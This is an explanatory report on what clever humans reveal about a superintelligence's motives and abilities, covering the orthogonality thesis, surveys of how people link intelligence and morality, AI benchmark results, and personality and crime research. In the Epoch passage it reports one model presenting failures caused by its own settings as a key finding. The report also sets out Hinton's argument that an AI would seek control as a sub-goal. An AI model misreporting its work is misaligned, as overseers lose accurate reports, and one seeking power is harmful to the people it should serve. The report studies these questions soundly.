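# What Human Intelligence Can Tell Us About the Motives of a Superintelligence

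## What would it take to learn about superintelligence from clever people?

A superintelligence is an AI that greatly exceeds the best humans at virtually all intellectual tasks. Nobody has built one, so people guessing at its motives usually start from the cleverest humans they know of. Their guesses take three everyday forms.

The hopeful version of the argument is that smart people are nicer, so a far smarter machine would be nicer still. The political scientist Majid Rafizadeh writes in *What if superintelligence were to make the world a better place?* that the most intelligent people tend to be among the kindest and most peaceful. A more modest version is that smart people mostly don't seek to dominate anyone, so a smart machine wouldn't either. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, holds this view. According to the title of a clip from Web3天空之城 (2026), *杨立昆：超级AI会夺权统治世界吗？*, the smartest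 people often have no wish to be rulers. The fearful version is that the smarter species rules the others. In Aldred's *New Hinton Interview*, a transcript from early 2025, the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton asks how many cases anyone knows of a much less intelligent thing controlling a more intelligent one. The Free Press' *You Are No Longer the Smartest Type of Thing on Earth* makes the point with pets, noting that an owner needed only a Band-Aid after a rabbit's accidental bite but would have died from a tiger's.

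All three observations could be true at once. As forecasts they conflict, so each needs something more than the observation behind it.

### Intelligence, goals and correlation

Intelligence here means the ability to learn, reason and find effective means to ends across many kinds of task. This definition leaves the ends open, which matters because a definition of intelligence can easily assume the answer about motives. Rafizadeh, who admits to using an unusual definition, ties high intelligence to seeing other people's point of view and disliking needless suffering. If "intelligent" includes those traits, intelligent people are kind by definition, and we can't infer from this whether a machine whose builders test it on mathematics and engineering would be kind.

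The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel describes the opposite error in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*. He had defined intelligence as the ability to achieve your goals across a wide range of domains. Someone replied that Donald Trump must then be the most intelligent person in the world, with Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin close behind. That definition makes intelligence the same thing as power, so the conclusion that we should fear a superintelligence follows from the definition alone. Patel answers that a president's power rests mostly on authority that millions of people accept, and that "the physicists are not running the world."

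Psychologists measure human intelligence with sets of mental tests. People who do well on one test tend to do well on the others, and general mental ability, or g, is the common factor behind that tendency. IQ scores are a rough measure of g. They have an average of 100 and a standard deviation (SD), the usual unit of spread, of 15 points. A person with an IQ of 130 is therefore two SDs above average.

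A correlation (r) is a number from -1 to 1 that measures how closely two traits go together, with 0 meaning no linear relation. Multiplying someone's distance from the average on one trait, in standard deviations (SDs), by r gives the best guess of their distance on the other. For illustration, if IQ and kindness correlated at 0.2, the best guess for someone with an IQ of 130, which is 2 SDs above average, would be that they are 0.4 SDs kinder than average. If both traits followed a bell curve, about a third of people with that IQ would still be less kind than the average person.

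"Kindness" is a loose term, and researchers more often study prosocial behaviour, meaning behaviour intended to benefit others, such as helping, sharing, cooperating or dealing honestly. Such behaviour can come from different goals. In *Is Superintelligence Necessarily Moral?*, Dung contrasts a final goal, which an agent wants for its own sake, with an instrumental goal such as money, which people want for what it buys. A shopkeeper may give correct change because they think cheating is wrong or because cheats lose customers, and an observer could not tell which until the shopkeeper had a chance to cheat safely.

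This report uses "superintelligence" as the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003) did in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, for an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field, including social skills and general wisdom. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue doesn't qualify because it could only play chess. According to Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, Trump ordered US federal agencies in September 2026 to write "Super Intelligence" wherever they had written "artificial intelligence". In official American usage, the term now covers even ordinary chatbots.

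### The orthogonality thesis and two claims mistaken for it

*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) gives the standard reply to the hopeful inference. Its orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. "Orthogonal" means at right angles, like the axes of a graph. If one axis is intelligence and the other is final goals, nearly every point on the graph stands for an agent that could exist. This is because skill at finding effective plans can serve any end. A system could be brilliant at planning and want only to count the grains of sand on the Philippine island of Boracay.

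Bostrom cautions that a very simple system may lack the memory to hold a complicated goal, and that a clever mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay clever for long. He adds in a footnote that a combination of intelligence and goal can be possible without being easy to build.

Three claims about intelligence and goals now circulate under the one name:

- Possibility: almost any combination of intelligence and final goal can exist.
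- Existing minds: among the minds that exist, intelligence and goals are uncorrelated.
- Forecast: in the AIs that people are likely to build, intelligence and goals will be uncorrelated.

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is the possibility claim. The name can confuse readers, because "orthogonal" often means "uncorrelated" in statistics. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on an effective altruism forum, reports two polls on what readers took the thesis to imply. In one, 14 of 16 respondents chose "no relationship or only an extremely weak relationship" between intelligence and goals. In a reworded version, 10 of 13 chose options about theoretical possibility. The samples were small and the answers changed with the wording, so the polls mainly show that the phrase has no single settled meaning.

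Critics also conflate the claims. *SciFi-Benchmark* (2025) presents current language models' common sense in science fiction scenarios as a challenge to the orthogonality thesis. But the thesis allows for models that are both intelligent and sensible. Myers and Everett (2026), in *Is An Intelligent Machine A Moral Machine?*, point out that it is compatible even with a positive correlation between intelligence and morality in practice. They add that more capable models today tend to agree more with human moral intuitions, which they attribute largely to deliberate safety training.

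Findings about people could not refute the possibility claim, however striking they were. If psychologists tested everyone alive with an IQ above 140 and found no cruel person among them, that would show that human genes and upbringing do not produce anyone both that intelligent and cruel. It would leave open whether some other process could. Bostrom describes human minds as a small, tight cluster in the space of possible minds, and illustrates this with the philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill, whose personalities seem far apart only to other humans. Human evidence can still support the possibility claim, since a single brilliant and cruel person proves that brilliance and cruelty can go together.

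Defenders of the orthogonality thesis accordingly use no human data when they argue that a superintelligence could have almost any goal. *Arguing orthogonality, published form*, which summarises a paper by Stuart Armstrong, first argues that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals are possible, both in theory and under the laws of physics. It then argues that if humans can build a human-level AI at all, they can build one with any of a very broad range of goals. Finally, it extends this result to any superintelligence that humans could build, directly or through other machines.

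The claim about existing minds is different because people are existing minds, so a reliable correlation between their intelligence and their final goals would count directly against it. But final goals have no natural order, so researchers must choose a scale, such as how much a person gives to strangers, before they can measure a correlation. Finding no correlation on that scale would not tell them whether intelligence is correlated with honesty or the wish for power.

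Findings about clever people support a forecast about superintelligence only if three further premises all hold. The first is that the studies measured what people want, when they may have measured only what people find prudent. The second is that whatever produces the pattern in people will also be present in the machine. If clever people behave well because they have good jobs to lose, the pattern gives no reason to expect the same of an AI with no job to lose. The same problem applies to motives that come from evolution, and LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argue that the wish to dominate is one of them. The third premise is that the pattern continues far above the range of intelligence in which anyone has observed it.

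*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) shows how much depends on the premise about causes. The paper dismisses a superintelligence that turns the Earth into paperclips as highly unrealistic, arguing that evolved intelligence is inherently value-laden because what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. That may well be right about organisms, but it applies to an AI only to the extent that the process that made the AI resembles evolution in the relevant way.

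Clever people are better evidence about some kinds of AI than others. Bostrom allows that an AI made by copying a human brain in fine detail might inherit that person's motives, though the copying or later enhancement could corrupt them. For other designs, predictions about an AI's motives may depend on facts that have little to do with clever people. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* mentions that most developers want AI with motives humans can live with. If such motives are about as easy to instil as any others, intelligent AIs will mostly have them.

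Training can also favour goals that nobody chose. *Emergent morality in AI weakens the orthogonality thesis*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, gives an example from Minecraft. An agent rewarded only for beating the game fails, while one rewarded for exploring and gathering resources is much more likely to win but is also trained to value those activities. Capability then goes together with certain goals, but those goals are unrelated to kindness.

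So the forecast that goals and intelligence will be uncorrelated in AI may well be false, but that alone would not be reassuring. The worry requires only that intelligence does not guarantee good goals. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) argues that training a system to be very good at reasoning from ends to means does not ensure that it will care about human welfare or dislike power. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson suspects that knowledge itself tends to improve what a mind wants, but he is disputing the forecast more than the possibility that a superintelligence could have bad goals.

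### Counterexample, pattern and mechanism

People put human cases to three different uses, and each use needs different evidence.

Clever people can serve as counterexamples. A single brilliant, cruel person refutes "intelligence guarantees goodness", and a single brilliant, gentle person refutes "intelligence entails ruthlessness", even if neither is typical. Myers and Everett cite people with psychopathy, who can be highly intelligent and understand moral norms quite well without feeling moved to follow them. Counterexamples are easy to find, but they prove little beyond the refutation. They are compatible with the claim that most intelligent agents are good, and with the claim that goodness arrives only at some level of intelligence above that of the cleverest human.

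A human case can also be one data point in a statistical pattern. The hopeful inference is usually of this kind, though Rafizadeh's version rests on personal acquaintance rather than a sample. An inference from a pattern depends on how strong the pattern is, who was in the sample, and what the researchers counted as one case. Patel, drawing on the economist Garett Jones, notes that a person's IQ is only modestly correlated with their income, while a nation's average IQ is strongly correlated with how it fares. (National IQ figures are themselves in dispute.) Patel's explanation is that the benefits of intelligence spill over to other people. Richard Trevithick invented the high-pressure steam engine and died poor, but Britain, which had many people like him, built an empire. Anyone who extends such figures to AI has to decide whether an AI that runs as thousands of cooperating copies is more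 like a person or a country, because the two answers give different forecasts.

The remaining use of human evidence is to identify mechanisms in people that engineers might copy or that might arise in a machine without being designed. Hinton's best-known proposal is to copy one such mechanism. BetaKit's *AI godfather Geoffrey Hinton says we must convince AI that it’s our mother* reports his advice to build "maternal instincts" into AI, because a mother and her baby are an example of a less intelligent party controlling a more intelligent one. ABC Color's *¿Y si el futuro de la IA es ser como una madre* (2026) reports that at a festival in Tenerife in October 2026, Hinton added a reason why the instinct might last in a system able to rewrite its own code. A mother may long to sleep while her baby cries, but she would not want to lose the instinct that wakes her, because she knows the baby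 would suffer.

The mother and baby are also a counterexample to Hinton's own generalisation that the more intelligent party is in charge. But the claim that maternal instinct could work as a mechanism in AI needs much more support. It depends on how the instinct works and whether anyone can reproduce it in software, much more than on how common devoted mothers are. Hinton himself calls the idea only the best on offer so far.

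Other mechanisms might arise in an AI without anyone copying them. In Aldred's transcript, Hinton observes that someone who wants to get to America must first get to the airport. He argues that an AI able to set such sub-goals for itself will soon notice that more control helps with almost any goal. People reason the same way when they seek money or political office as a means to something else. If that reasoning is enough to make an AI seek power, the AI doesn't need a human appetite for it, and the modest ambitions of physicists are no reassurance.

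### What people infer about machines

In nine studies with a total of 3,895 participants, Myers and Everett tested how readily ordinary people infer goodness from intelligence. They preregistered every study, filing their plans before they collected the data. The four pilot studies were about AI alone. For the five main studies, they recruited British participants online and compared an AI called OmegaAI with a man called Tom.

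In one study, participants read that experts had found the agent extremely high or very low in either intelligence or morality. They then rated on a seven-point scale how intelligent, moral, trustworthy and dangerous they expected it to be. Another study used a before-and-after design, in which the agent began very low in one trait and then a pill (for Tom) or an advance in machine learning (for OmegaAI) raised it drastically.

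Participants expected the more intelligent agent to be more moral, whether it was a man or a machine. In the study with fixed descriptions, the level of intelligence accounted for about 11 percent of the variation in expected morality. Participants also expected the more moral agent to be more intelligent, and the level of morality accounted for about 15 percent of the variation in expected intelligence. In the before-and-after study, when the agent's intelligence rose, expected morality increased by 0.89 of a point more for the machine, OmegaAI, than for the man, Tom.

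A participant who calls a clever agent "moral" might reasonably mean only that it understands moral rules. The later studies therefore separated moral competence (knowing the norms, foreseeing good and bad outcomes, justifying an action) from moral motivation (wanting to avoid harm, to help and to be fair). Participants also read instructions to think of intelligence purely as effectiveness at reaching whatever goal the agent has. In the study with fixed descriptions, intelligence accounted for half of the variation in expected competence and 16 percent of the variation in expected motivation. The second figure is more informative because the definition left the agent's goals entirely open, yet participants still expected a more effective agent to care more about others.

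Participants in two studies then judged how an increase in the agent's intelligence would affect its traits. In Study 2b, they rated the agent before and after the increase. In Study 3, they directly estimated how much the increase would raise or lower each trait. The figures are effect sizes in standard deviations.

| Expected change | Tom, Study 2b | OmegaAI, Study 2b | Tom, Study 3 | OmegaAI, Study 3 |
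|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moral motivation | +0.56 | +1.07 | +0.89 | +0.92 |
| Trustworthiness | +0.12 | +1.05 | +0.22 | +0.78 |
| Danger | +0.29 | -0.17 | +0.20 | +0.46 |

More intelligence made participants trust the machine considerably more, but the 0.12 difference in their trust of the man is too small to distinguish from zero. The results for danger were inconsistent: participants rated OmegaAI slightly less dangerous in one study, though the evidence was weak, and clearly more dangerous in the other. Myers and Everett suggest that intelligence has opposing effects on perceived danger because it makes an agent seem both better-intentioned and more able to do harm.

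The comparison between humans and AI is also less settled than the basic inference. Intelligence raised expected morality more for OmegaAI than for humans in both studies that took ratings before and after, but Study 3 found no such difference, and neither did the study of moral motivation with fixed descriptions. All the studies used short written descriptions of imaginary agents, from which participants learned little except how intelligent the agents were. Some participants may have assumed that well-meaning developers built OmegaAI, although the before-and-after stories mentioned only a technical breakthrough.

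Where people did distinguish between humans and machines, they linked intelligence to morality more strongly in machines, while the arguments would support the opposite. Humans depend on one another's cooperation, so a clever human has practical reasons to take morality seriously, and Myers and Everett see fewer reasons to expect the link in a machine. They tentatively suggest that people may think morality comes naturally to humans, but that a machine would have to work it out through computing power.

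## Are the ablest people a guide to what a superintelligence could do?

Even leaving motives aside, geniuses may be a poor guide to a superintelligence's abilities, because reasoning from them assumes that the machine would only have more of the abilities a genius has. A machine could outdo a genius by thinking faster, by running many copies of itself at once, or by having thoughts that no person could have.

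### Faster, more numerous or better

Bostrom named each of these possibilities in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but much faster. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading group's summary of the chapter, adds that the outside world would seem very slow to such a mind, which might cope by being tiny or virtual.

A human genius is a good model for this form because it thinks human thoughts, only faster. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, suggested in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* that powerful AI would work at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. At that rate, a forty-year career in mathematics would take between about five months and four years. The model fails where work has to wait for physical processes, such as the growth of cells in a biology experiment, which faster thinking doesn't speed up.

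A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects. According to EA Forum's *Collective superintelligence*, the whole must vastly outperform any current cognitive system across many very general domains, which rules out today's companies and universities. It works best on tasks that divide into parts, and it improves when it gains members or organises them better. The human model for it is an institution. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* relays Anthropic's account of an engineer who asked the model Claude Fable 5.2 to design an operating system. The model coordinated more than 1,000 subagents, which wrote and tested code around the clock for eight days, and the resulting system boots on a laptop. A software company is a much better comparison for this than one gifted programmer, though a company's employees have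 learned different things and can catch one another's mistakes, while copies of one model would probably miss the same ones.

EA Forum's *Quality superintelligence* defines this form of superintelligence as a system at least as fast as a typical human mind but "qualitatively much more intelligent". It could do intellectual work that people in practice cannot do at all. Geniuses give only a faint hint of this, since most people would not have discovered general relativity even with a few extra centuries. The gap between people and other animals is a better model, since a thousand chimpanzees with a thousand years would not work out the orbit of Mars. Bostrom argues that this gap comes largely from the design of the human brain, citing isolated hunter-gatherer bands, which have impressive skills without a large civilisation to draw on.

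In principle, a person with enough paper and patience can carry out any computation step by step, so one objection is that a quality superintelligence would merely be quicker. But the person might need longer than the age of the universe, and could finish without understanding the answer. The line between speed and quality is blurred, but the distinction still matters a great deal in practice.

In a 2024 essay, Amodei summed up powerful AI as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". The phrase covers speed and numbers, since he had in mind millions of copies, each much faster than a person. It leaves out quality of thought, because people already know what geniuses are like. In his 2026 sequel, *The Adolescence of Technology*, he imagines 50 million people "much more capable than any Nobel Prize winner". They are above the human range, but the reader still has to imagine them as people and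 isn't told what they could think that a laureate couldn't.

### How wide is the human range?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the dangers of superintelligence, holds that the distance from a dull person to Einstein is tiny on the scale of possible minds. It looks large to us because we mostly compare ourselves with other people. Biology gives this view some support, since the dull person and Einstein have brains of about the same size, with the same parts, built from nearly the same genes. If Yudkowsky is right, an AI that improves at a steady pace should go from the dull person's level to Einstein's very quickly and keep improving.

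The research group AI Impacts looked up how long machines took to cross the human range at particular tasks. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) reports that human chess ratings run from around 800 for a beginner to a record of 2882. Programs played like beginners almost as soon as they could play at all, and then took about 49 years to become superhuman. Two companion pages, *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (2020) and *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020), cover the board game Go and a test of recognising what is in a photograph.

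| Task | Years to reach human beginner level | Years to cross the human range | Further years to the best result of 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | about 0 | about 49 | about 11 |
| Go | 0 to 19 | more than 30 | 3 |
| Recognising images | more than 14 | 3 | 5 |

For the video game StarCraft, AI Impacts puts the climb from beginner to high professional level at about twenty years.

These figures count against the prediction that machines will pass quickly through the human range. Chess programs spent about 49 of their first 60 years inside it. But the figures are weaker evidence about Yudkowsky's underlying claim, partly because the distance from beginner to champion reflects practice as well as talent, and even Einstein would have been a beginner in his first game of chess. In the image test, the range ran from an untrained person to a trained one, so it mostly reflects practice.

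How many years AI takes to cross the human range also depends on how many people are working on the problem and how fast computers are improving. Some recent progress has been much faster. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that in six months the best models went from struggling with the strategy video game Slay the Spire to winning over 90% of runs. Those runs were at the game's base difficulty, so they don't show that the models crossed the whole human range.

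Yudkowsky is talking about how minds are built, while the AI Impacts figures measure how well they perform, so the human range could be narrow in design and wide in performance. Wai (2014), drawing on earlier work, places a third of the entire range of human ability within the top 1%, which begins at an IQ of about 135. People whom others would simply call clever can therefore differ greatly in ability.

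If small differences between brains come with such large differences in performance, it would be rash to assume that a very different design could add only a little. The gains might shrink at some point, but evidence from humans can't settle whether they would, because no human brain has a very different design.

### What people at 1 in 10,000 go on to do

The best evidence on exceptional ability comes from people whom psychologists identified as children, before they had achieved anything. In *Who Rises to the Top?*, Kell, Lubinski and Benbow (2013) followed 320 people who had taken the SAT, an American college entrance test, before the age of 13. Each had scored at least 700 out of 800 in mathematics or 630 in the verbal part, which put them in the top 1 in 10,000 of their age group for that kind of reasoning. On a bell curve, a score that rare is about 3.7 standard deviations above average,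 equivalent to an IQ of 156.

Lubinski, Webb and colleagues (2001) found in *Top 1 in 10,000* that these people, in their early twenties, were pursuing doctorates at over 50 times the usual rate. By their mid-thirties, 44% held a doctorate, counting medical and law degrees, compared with about 23% of people in the top 1% of ability and about 2% of the general public. By age 38, 7.5% had tenure at a research-intensive university. Forty-nine people, or 15%, held patents, compared with roughly 1% of Americans. Fourteen had founded companies, and one was advising the president of the United States on national policy.

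The jump from 23% to 44% suggests that extra ability still matters very far up the scale. We can't tell from it how much, because few families have a twelve-year-old sit a college entrance test, and those that do may also help their children in other ways. Kell and colleagues reject the idea that such children will thrive in any school, and write that ability, motivation and opportunity are all necessary.

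Achievement within the group was very unequal. Seven people had received more than 77% of all the grant money, and one had made 500 of the 872 musical productions. Median income at 33, among the 225 who reported it, was $80,000. Their jobs included transplant surgeon and vice president of an international investment bank, but also family doctor, Marine gunnery sergeant and regional director of a chauffeur service. Kell and colleagues relied on internet searches for the later follow-up, so they may have missed some achievements. The SAT also could not distinguish the very best mathematicians from one another, because many of them had scored close to the maximum at 13.

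This record probably understates what a superintelligence could do in one respect. Each of the 320 people had one career and could do only so much at once, but a machine of the same ability could run as thousands of copies. The record also contains no example of quality superintelligence, since nobody in the group did anything as far beyond other people's understanding as algebra is beyond a chimpanzee's. The group produced patents, novels and scientific papers, which less able people also produce, but less often.

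### Do AI abilities rise together?

Kell and colleagues chose their participants for one outstanding score, but for 94% of them the weaker of their two scores was also in the top 1%. This is the pattern behind g, and because of it, someone who learns that a new colleague is a brilliant mathematician can reasonably expect them to follow a complicated contract too.

Researchers have looked for the same pattern in AI by comparing models' scores across benchmarks, the standard tests for AI, as they would compare people's scores across tests. *AI Cartography* says many leaderboards naively assume that each benchmark measures a separate, unrelated ability. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) analysed 19 models with scores on five benchmarks of general knowledge, mathematics, coding and science. A single component (a weighted sum of the scores) captured 90% of the variation between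 models, compared with the usual 40 to 60% in people. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that one factor accounted for 75% of the variation across 156 models and ten benchmarks. An earlier study, reviewed in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), put the share at 65.6%.

AI appears to have a stronger general factor than humans do, but much of this may be because newer models are better than older ones at nearly everything, so scores on different tests rise together. The same would happen if a psychologist gave the tests to children aged from four to sixteen and ignored their ages. Krakauer makes this point about model generations, and adds that models learn from overlapping data and that companies train with known benchmarks in mind.

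Comparing models of similar age removes some of the problem. On a set of four benchmarks, the main component's share was 92% for eight models released from March 2023 to March 2024. It was 64% for four models released from September 2024 on, when companies began selling models that reason at length before they answer. Specialisation could explain the fall, but so few models were compared that it could also be due to chance.

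Even a strong general factor would mean only that a model that beats other models at mathematics tends to beat them at coding too, not that it is equally good at both compared with people. A model could outscore every other model on every test and still be far above the best human at one task and below an ordinary office worker at another.

In November 2026, Anthropic's model Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. The proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. thezvi reports in *AI #196* that Anthropic later used Claude to shorten it from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. A person who had played a large part in such a proof would count as one of the great mathematicians.

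The same month, the research group Epoch AI published a test of six models on work its own staff do. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found that none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even the two at the top of its index of benchmark results.

Epoch's previous round, in October, shows what kind of failure this was. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) graded models on tasks such as designing graphics and planning research, using the criteria they use for colleagues. The best two models met 65% of the criteria on average. One of them, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, ran an experiment on other models but allowed them too little text to work with, so 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. Claude Fable 5.1, given many examples of Epoch's style,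 drew a chart so crowded that it was hard to read.

Epoch's tasks leaned towards those that AI still fails, because Epoch had dropped a basic chart-making task that Fable 5.1 usually did acceptably at the first try. Work that meets 65% of the criteria can also save someone time, although a person has to find and fix the rest. A great mathematician might well fail Epoch's tasks on their first day too, but would probably notice that a fifth of an experiment had returned nothing because of their own settings.

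AI agents have similar gaps in everyday errands. UA.News' *AI agents failed over a third of everyday tasks* describes ShellBench, a test in which AI agents handle emails, calendars and bills. Leading agents failed more than a third of their attempts, and in 79.5% of cases they missed that someone had to pick up a child from school. The best agent, GPT-6 Astra, tried each task three times under identical conditions and succeeded every time on fewer than half of the tasks.

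Hong and colleagues found that models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding, and worse on open-ended ones that call for judgment. Proving a theorem in Lean is about as clearly defined as a task can be, because a computer can check the proof. Reviewers have noticed the same unevenness when using the models. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, complains that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but has great difficulty telling what the user wanted. One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* is more generous. It describes Fable 5.2 writing six working games for a tiny keyboard with no public instructions, and calls the model "almost" as good as most experts at most intellectual work on a computer, with gaps that have become harder to describe.

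### What a genius shows about a mind beyond the human range

The greatest human achievements are a lower bound on what a superintelligence could do. Brains are physical things, and some of them have produced general relativity, so a machine can in principle do work of that standard. A superintelligence would by definition be able to. We can also roughly estimate what greater speed or numbers would add, by asking what a great scientist would do with a hundred times as many working hours, or what a research institute would do if every member were that good.

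The abilities of the best humans are not an upper limit. Chess programs kept improving for at least eleven years after they had overtaken every human player. We do not know how far a mind could surpass people in science or persuasion, and we cannot find out by studying more geniuses.

Geniuses are also a misleading guide to the systems that come before superintelligence. They have ordinary competence alongside their talents, so people expect a machine that proves a famous theorem to manage a calendar reliably. People may also make the opposite mistake and conclude that a machine that muddles a calendar can't be dangerous in other ways. The systems of 2026 are not superintelligences, because they still fall short of people at too many things. But they already surpass nearly everyone at some tasks that people regard as the height of intelligence, and no human has ever had that combination of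 strengths and weaknesses.

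## Are more intelligent people kinder, more honest or less violent?

On personality questionnaires, more intelligent people rate their own kindness about as highly as other people rate theirs. The largest collection of evidence is Kevin Stanek and Deniz Ones's *Meta-analytic relations between personality and cognitive ability* (2023), which pools 60,690 correlations between personality traits and mental abilities. According to the psychologist Stewart-Williams, these come from 1,235 earlier studies of more than two million people from over fifty countries.

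*Intelligence-Personality Relations* (Stanek and Ones, 2023), an appendix to that paper, reports how each trait correlates with general mental ability (g), after correcting for measurement error. A short test or a vague questionnaire adds random noise to people's scores, which makes a real link look weaker than it is. The corrected figures estimate how strong each link would look without that noise.

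The table gives the traits closest to kindness and its opposites. The last column leaves out Project Talent, a survey that tested several hundred thousand American high-school students in 1960.

| Trait | Correlation with g | Samples | People | Correlation without Project Talent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | -0.01 | 375 | 329,621 | -0.01 |
| Politeness | 0.00 | 15 | 7,747 | 0.00 |
| Compassion | 0.26 | 17 | 357,568 | -0.01 |
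| Lack of aggression | 0.00 | 37 | 23,318 | 0.00 |
| Trust | 0.09 | 67 | 22,517 | 0.09 |
| Tolerance | 0.22 | 37 | 18,214 | 0.22 |
| Machiavellianism | 0.01 | 17 | 3,247 | 0.01 |
| Narcissism | 0.03 | 15 | 8,609 | 0.03 |
| Dominance | 0.11 | 159 | 418,630 | 0.10 |

Agreeableness is the broadest of these traits and covers warmth, consideration and willingness to cooperate. Its correlation with intelligence is -0.01, so the best guess is that someone with an IQ of 145 is 0.03 SDs less agreeable than average, a difference nobody would notice. The studies behind this average are mostly consistent with one another. Stanek and Ones estimate that the true correlation falls between -0.12 and 0.09 in about 80% of the populations that researchers might study.

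The results for unpleasant traits are much the same. Machiavellianism is a readiness to manipulate people for one's own ends, and intelligent people admit to it about as often as anyone else. The table's small positive figure for dominance is slight evidence against LeCun's view that the smartest people have little wish to rule, although a person can score high on dominance just by liking to take charge of meetings.

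Tolerance is the main exception. More intelligent people describe themselves as more accepting of others, but the estimated correlation ranges from about zero in some populations to nearly 0.5 in others. Accepting people who live differently is also not the same as wanting to help them.

### The compassion figure

The correlation of 0.26 between intelligence and compassion would be the best evidence in the table for the hopeful inference, but more than 99% of the people behind it came from Project Talent. A correlation that size would make someone with an IQ of 130 about half a standard deviation more compassionate, on average, than the typical person. *Intelligence-Personality Relations Excluding Project Talent* (Stanek and Ones, 2023) reports a correlation of -0.01 across the other 16 samples, which total 3,021 people.

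Meta-analyses give large samples more weight because chance affects their results less. But a large sample doesn't help if the survey itself biases the answers in one direction. Stanek and Ones warn that one huge study can distort a pooled result when it is unlike the others.

Project Talent looks unusual. Leaving it out reduces the correlation between intelligence and industriousness from 0.32 to 0.13, and the correlation with orderliness, in the narrow sense of keeping things in order, from 0.17 to -0.03. The correlation with moodiness shrinks from -0.29 to -0.08. So the brighter students in that survey described themselves as tidier, calmer and harder-working, as well as kinder, to a degree that other studies don't find. They may have known better which answers would make a good impression. Weaker readers may also have misunderstood some questions and answered more randomly.

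Only 3,021 people remain, but that is enough to make a true average anywhere near 0.26 very unlikely. Tests of inductive reasoning (finding the rule behind a series of examples) allow a larger check, because the studies other than Project Talent include 25,481 people. Without Project Talent, the correlation between inductive reasoning and compassion falls from 0.13 to -0.05.

### Honesty, and the trouble with asking people

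*Personality and Intelligence* (Anglim, Dunlop and colleagues, 2022) is a smaller meta-analysis, with 162,636 people in 272 samples. It used only four families of questionnaire, so that "compassion", for example, would mean much the same thing in each study. Its correlations are uncorrected, but correction barely changes a correlation close to zero.

Agreeableness again had no correlation with intelligence. Anglim and colleagues also found a correlation of only 0.02 between intelligence and honesty-humility, a trait that includes sincerity and fairness, in 32,165 people. The correlation for fairness, which here means being unwilling to cheat or steal, was 0.01. The largest correlation for any part of the trait was 0.06, for caring little about wealth and status.

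The correlation between kindness and intelligence depended on the questionnaire. For compassion, it was 0.10 on one questionnaire and 0.01 on another. For altruism, it was -0.07 on a third, which more people had filled in. Anglim and colleagues also found little sign of curved relationships, such as kindness that falls with intelligence at first and then rises among very intelligent people.

According to *Relationships between Personality and Cognitive Ability*, the early psychologist Edward Thorndike expected virtues to correlate with mental ability, much as mental abilities correlate with one another. Neither meta-analysis supports this for kindness or honesty.

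Single studies give much more varied results, so people can cite them to argue either that clever people are kind or that they are unkind. *Cognitive Ability, Personality, and Psychopathology* (Colom and Shih Ma, 2024) found a correlation of -0.24 between agreeableness and general ability among 299 Spanish students. Clearer Thinking, a website that runs its own psychological studies, found a correlation of 0.12.

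All these figures come from people describing themselves, and more intelligent people might be better at hiding their faults. If so, intelligence should correlate more strongly with agreeableness when people have something to gain from looking good. Anglim and colleagues found a correlation of 0.01 in ordinary research settings and -0.02 in high-stakes ones, mostly job applications, so the more intelligent applicants don't seem to have flattered themselves any more than the others did.

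People may not act as they describe themselves in questionnaires. The two are somewhat connected, since *Agreeableness and Its Consequences* (2022), a review of meta-analyses, links agreeableness to teamwork and an orientation towards social norms. But for serious wrongdoing, there is better evidence than questionnaires.

### Crime

More intelligent men commit fewer recorded crimes. *Intelligence and criminal behavior in a total birth cohort* (Schwartz, Savolainen et al., 2015) studied Finnish men born in 1987, using nine measures of offending from official records. The test scores came from military service, so the study included no women. It covered 21,513 men, according to *Dull minds and criminal acts* (Thompson, 2015), a blog post that quotes the paper.

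The tests placed each man in one of nine bands of ability. Men in the lowest three bands were 3.6 times as likely as those in the top three to have a felony conviction by age 21. Thompson reads the paper's graph as showing a violent crime rate about ten times as high in the bottom fifth as in the top fifth.

Offending fell in an almost straight line as ability rose over most of the range, so men well above average offended less than men slightly above average. But the second-lowest group offended more than the lowest, which Thompson suggests may be because some of the least able men live under the supervision of carers. Offending also rose slightly among the most intelligent.

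The link with crime looks much stronger than anything on the questionnaires partly because it is expressed as a ratio, 3.6. Serious crime is rare, so a modest correlation can produce a large ratio between the top and bottom of the scale. The encyclopedia article *Intelligence and Crime* describes research in which IQ correlated with registered crime at about -0.20 to -0.25. Those correlations are stronger than nearly all the others in the table above, but IQ would still be a poor predictor of whether a particular person is a criminal.

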